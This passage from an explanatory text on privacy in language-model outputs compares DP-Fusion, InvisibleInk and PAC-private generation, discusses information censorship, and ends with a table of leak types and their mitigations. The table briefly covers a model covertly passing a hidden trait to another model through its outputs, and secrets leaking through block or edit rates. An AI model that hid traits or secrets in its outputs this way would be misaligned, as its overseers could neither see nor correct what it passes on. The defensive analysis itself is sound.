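| DP-Fusion | Labelled words in a document | ε = 16 to 66, δ = 0.001 | Perplexity of 1.42 to 1.46 (1.46 with the words removed, 1.03 for the original) | One per group of words, plus one |
| InvisibleInk | Each source document | ε = 10, δ = 0.000001 | Similarity of 72% to 75% (68.6% with no private documents) | 8 to 32 |
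| PAC-private generation | Whether a record was in the training data | Membership guesses at most 51.08% correct after a million tokens | Keeps 74% to 84% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning | 128, in a batch |

An ε of 16 allows the odds to change by a factor of nearly nine million, so DP-Fusion's formal limit is very weak. The attack tests are more reassuring, though they cover only the attacks that the researchers tried. The best attack picked the right candidate 27% of the time at the strictest setting and 29% at the loosest, about the same as when the model never received the private words. Even the loosest setting closed only about 8% of the perplexity gap between the redacted document and the original, so the gain in quality was small. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger benefit for documents with more private details. For documents like these court cases, removing the details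 is simpler and almost as good.

DP-Fusion's guarantee also covers only words labelled as private. When the researchers tested automatic labelling, Presidio missed 3.9% of the private details in the court cases.

InvisibleInk's ε of 10 allows one document to change an output's probability by a factor of about 22,000. When Vinod and colleagues lowered ε to 1 with batches of seven documents, the similarity score fell to 66.9%, below the score with no private documents. Larger batches help, but the method uses each document for only one new text, so 1,013 court cases in batches of 31 can produce at most 32 texts. The guarantee is for single documents, so a patient with twenty notes in a collection has weaker protection than a patient with one.

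The limit for PAC-private generation comes from mutual information, which measures how much the output can reveal about the secret choice of subset. Each token may reveal at most 2⁻³² nats, so a million tokens may reveal at most about 0.00023 nats. The chance of a correct membership guess is then at most 50% + √(0.00023 / 2), or 51.08%. This calculation assumes that the reader starts with even odds on each record, because half of the subsets contain it. A reader who already knows which subset was chosen also knows which records are in it. Differential privacy does not depend on the reader's starting odds, and Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani describe it as the stronger guarantee.

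The weaker guarantee allows much better text. The researchers compared their method with PMixED, which achieves differential privacy by pulling private models' predictions towards those of a public model. They set both methods to the same limit on membership guesses. Their method kept 98% of its noise-free accuracy gain, whether it covered 100 tokens or a million. PMixED kept at most 56% for 100 tokens and 3% for a million, because it has to spread a fixed privacy budget over more tokens. The researchers used their own version of PMixED and fewer private models than its developers did, and a larger dataset might narrow the gap. Generating text from 128 models took five times as long as from one.

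Limiting inference doesn't stop disclosure. In one test, 64 subsets contained a planted record, and the researchers forced the models for those subsets to vote for a token from it. With enough noise, the output no longer showed whether the real subset contained the record, but the token still appeared about half the time either way. If the token were part of someone's password, an output filter would still have to block it.

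### Why protecting each record doesn't hide the whole dataset

Randomised response protects each patient's answer while letting researchers estimate the share of patients who have the disease. If that share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is ¼ + p/2, so researchers can estimate p by doubling the observed share and subtracting ½. The 95% margin of error is about 5.4 percentage points with 1,000 patients and about 0.5 with 100,000. A larger dataset makes the estimate more accurate without changing the protection for each patient.

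Differential privacy limits the effect of one person's record on the output, and the limit becomes weaker as more records differ. Suppose a hospital wants to hide whether 5% or 10% of its 1,000 patients have HIV. The two datasets differ in 50 records. With ε = 1 for each person and δ = 0, the output can change the odds of 10% versus 5% by a factor of up to e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. To limit that factor to e, the hospital would need an ε of 0.02 for each person, which would require 50 times as much noise in a published count.

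The same is true of private text. InvisibleInk scores well when its documents resemble the collection as a whole, so a common diagnosis in the real notes should be common in the generated ones. PAC-private generation adds no noise where the 128 models agree. Each model is trained on a random half of the records, so every half contains roughly the same share of women or of HIV patients, and the models are likely to learn similar patterns. A competitor could still estimate that share from many outputs.

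An operator who wants to hide a property of the whole dataset has to protect that property directly. They can remove the attribute before training, or change the mix of records until the share with that attribute matches a figure that is already public. Removing a diagnosis from medical notes makes the model less useful to doctors, and changing the mix can make it wrong about how common a disease is. Another option is to train the model's outputs towards a target share, which reduced the accuracy of known attacks but doesn't guarantee that the property stays hidden.

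### Information censorship

Glukhov and colleagues propose a limit similar to differential privacy, which protects the people in a dataset. Their limit applies to any conclusion that a reader shouldn't reach, including one that depends on no particular record. Under (k, ε) information censorship, the expected "impermissible information leakage" over k exchanges must be at most ε. This measure rises as the reader becomes more confident in the forbidden answer. The limit must hold for every set of k questions and for every reader in a group that the operator defines by the readers' initial beliefs.

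Their example of a mechanism is a version of randomised response. It sends the model's reply with probability t and otherwise sends something that reveals nothing, such as an empty message. To limit the expected leakage of one reply to ε, it sets

t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from any reply),

or 1 if that is smaller.

Suppose a patient thinks there is a 1% chance that Dana Reid is having dialysis, and the worst reply would confirm it. The leakage would be 1 × ln(1 / 0.01), or 4.61 nats. If the operator allows 0.1 nats, t is 0.1 / 4.61, so the chatbot answers about one in 46 of the questions it treats this way. If honest users get nothing from an empty message, the chatbot is only 2.2% as useful to them for those questions.

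The patient can ask again, and after 50 attempts would have a 67% chance of at least one real reply. The operator could keep the total for 50 questions within 0.1 nats by allowing 0.002 nats for each, but the chatbot would then answer only about one question in 2,300.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on what honest users can learn under any mechanism that meets the condition for single replies. The information a user gains about their own question can't exceed the sum of three amounts:

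- ε
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the forbidden one
- whatever the reply reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question

The mechanism still lets patients find out the opening hours, because these don't depend on Dana Reid's diagnosis. But a colleague who asks whether Reid needs a lift home from dialysis wants almost the same information as someone prying into her health, and the mechanism can't give a clear answer to one and not the other.

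The assumptions behind (k, ε) censorship are hard to meet for an open-ended chatbot. The operator needs the worst leakage over every possible prompt but can test only some of them, so the true maximum may be higher than the measured one, in which case t should have been lower. The operator also has to decide which readers to include. For a reader who starts with a one-in-a-million belief, confirmation scores 13.8 nats, three times as much as for the patient who starts at 1%.

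The limits on single replies can be summed to bound the total leakage only if the replies are independent once the secret is fixed. Otherwise the bound needs an extra term for the dependence between them. In the salary example, nearly all the leakage comes from the dependence between the two averages. The proof also assumes that the questions are fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can choose each question after reading the previous answer. It covers k exchanges with one reader, but several people can share what they learn.

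Even if all the assumptions hold, the limit applies only to average leakage. In the dialysis example, one reader in 46 gets the full confirmation after a single question, but the expected leakage is only 0.1 nats because the others receive empty messages. With coin-toss randomised response, by contrast, no single answer can multiply anyone's odds by more than 3. For a diagnosis or a password, a limit that holds for every output is preferable.

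The calculation becomes practical when the operator also restricts the questions and replies. If a booking system has 50 possible questions, 20 replies and a short list of likely readers, software can check every combination, and sequences of them up to a modest length. The operator could then look for the most useful set of replies that stays within the limit, without sending empty messages at random.

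### Choosing a check and a limit for each leak

No single method covers every leak. For each kind of leak, the table lists a way to detect it and a measure to reduce it. Measures in the last column that involve training reduce leakage but do not guarantee a limit on it.

| Leak | Check that detects it | Measure that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The reply states the secret word for word | Search for patterns and known secrets | Keep the secret out of the context, or use placeholders |
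| The reply paraphrases or implies the secret | Linguistic judge that knows the task and the recipient | Pass on only the details that the recipient may have, or use a fixed set of replies |
| Harmless-looking replies vary with a secret in the context | Decoder trained on the same model, with shuffled secrets as a control | Separate contexts, or training for outputs that don't vary with the secret |
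| Several permitted answers combine to reveal a record | Log of all answers, with a test of what they determine together | One fixed set of figures for everyone, or differential privacy with a total budget |
| Outputs show that a record was in the training data | Membership test against records set aside at random | Differentially private training, or private prediction |
| Outputs reveal a property of the whole dataset | Comparison of many outputs with those of the base model | Removing the attribute or changing the mix of records before training, or training towards a target share |
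| Outputs pass a hidden trait to another model | Search for the system prompt that best explains the outputs | Generating the training data from a model without the trait |
| Blocks and edits reveal the secret | Comparison of block and edit rates under different secrets | Rules that depend only on the request and earlier answers |
| Length or timing reveals the secret | Classifier trained on packet sizes and delays | Complete replies in standard sizes, sent after a fixed delay |
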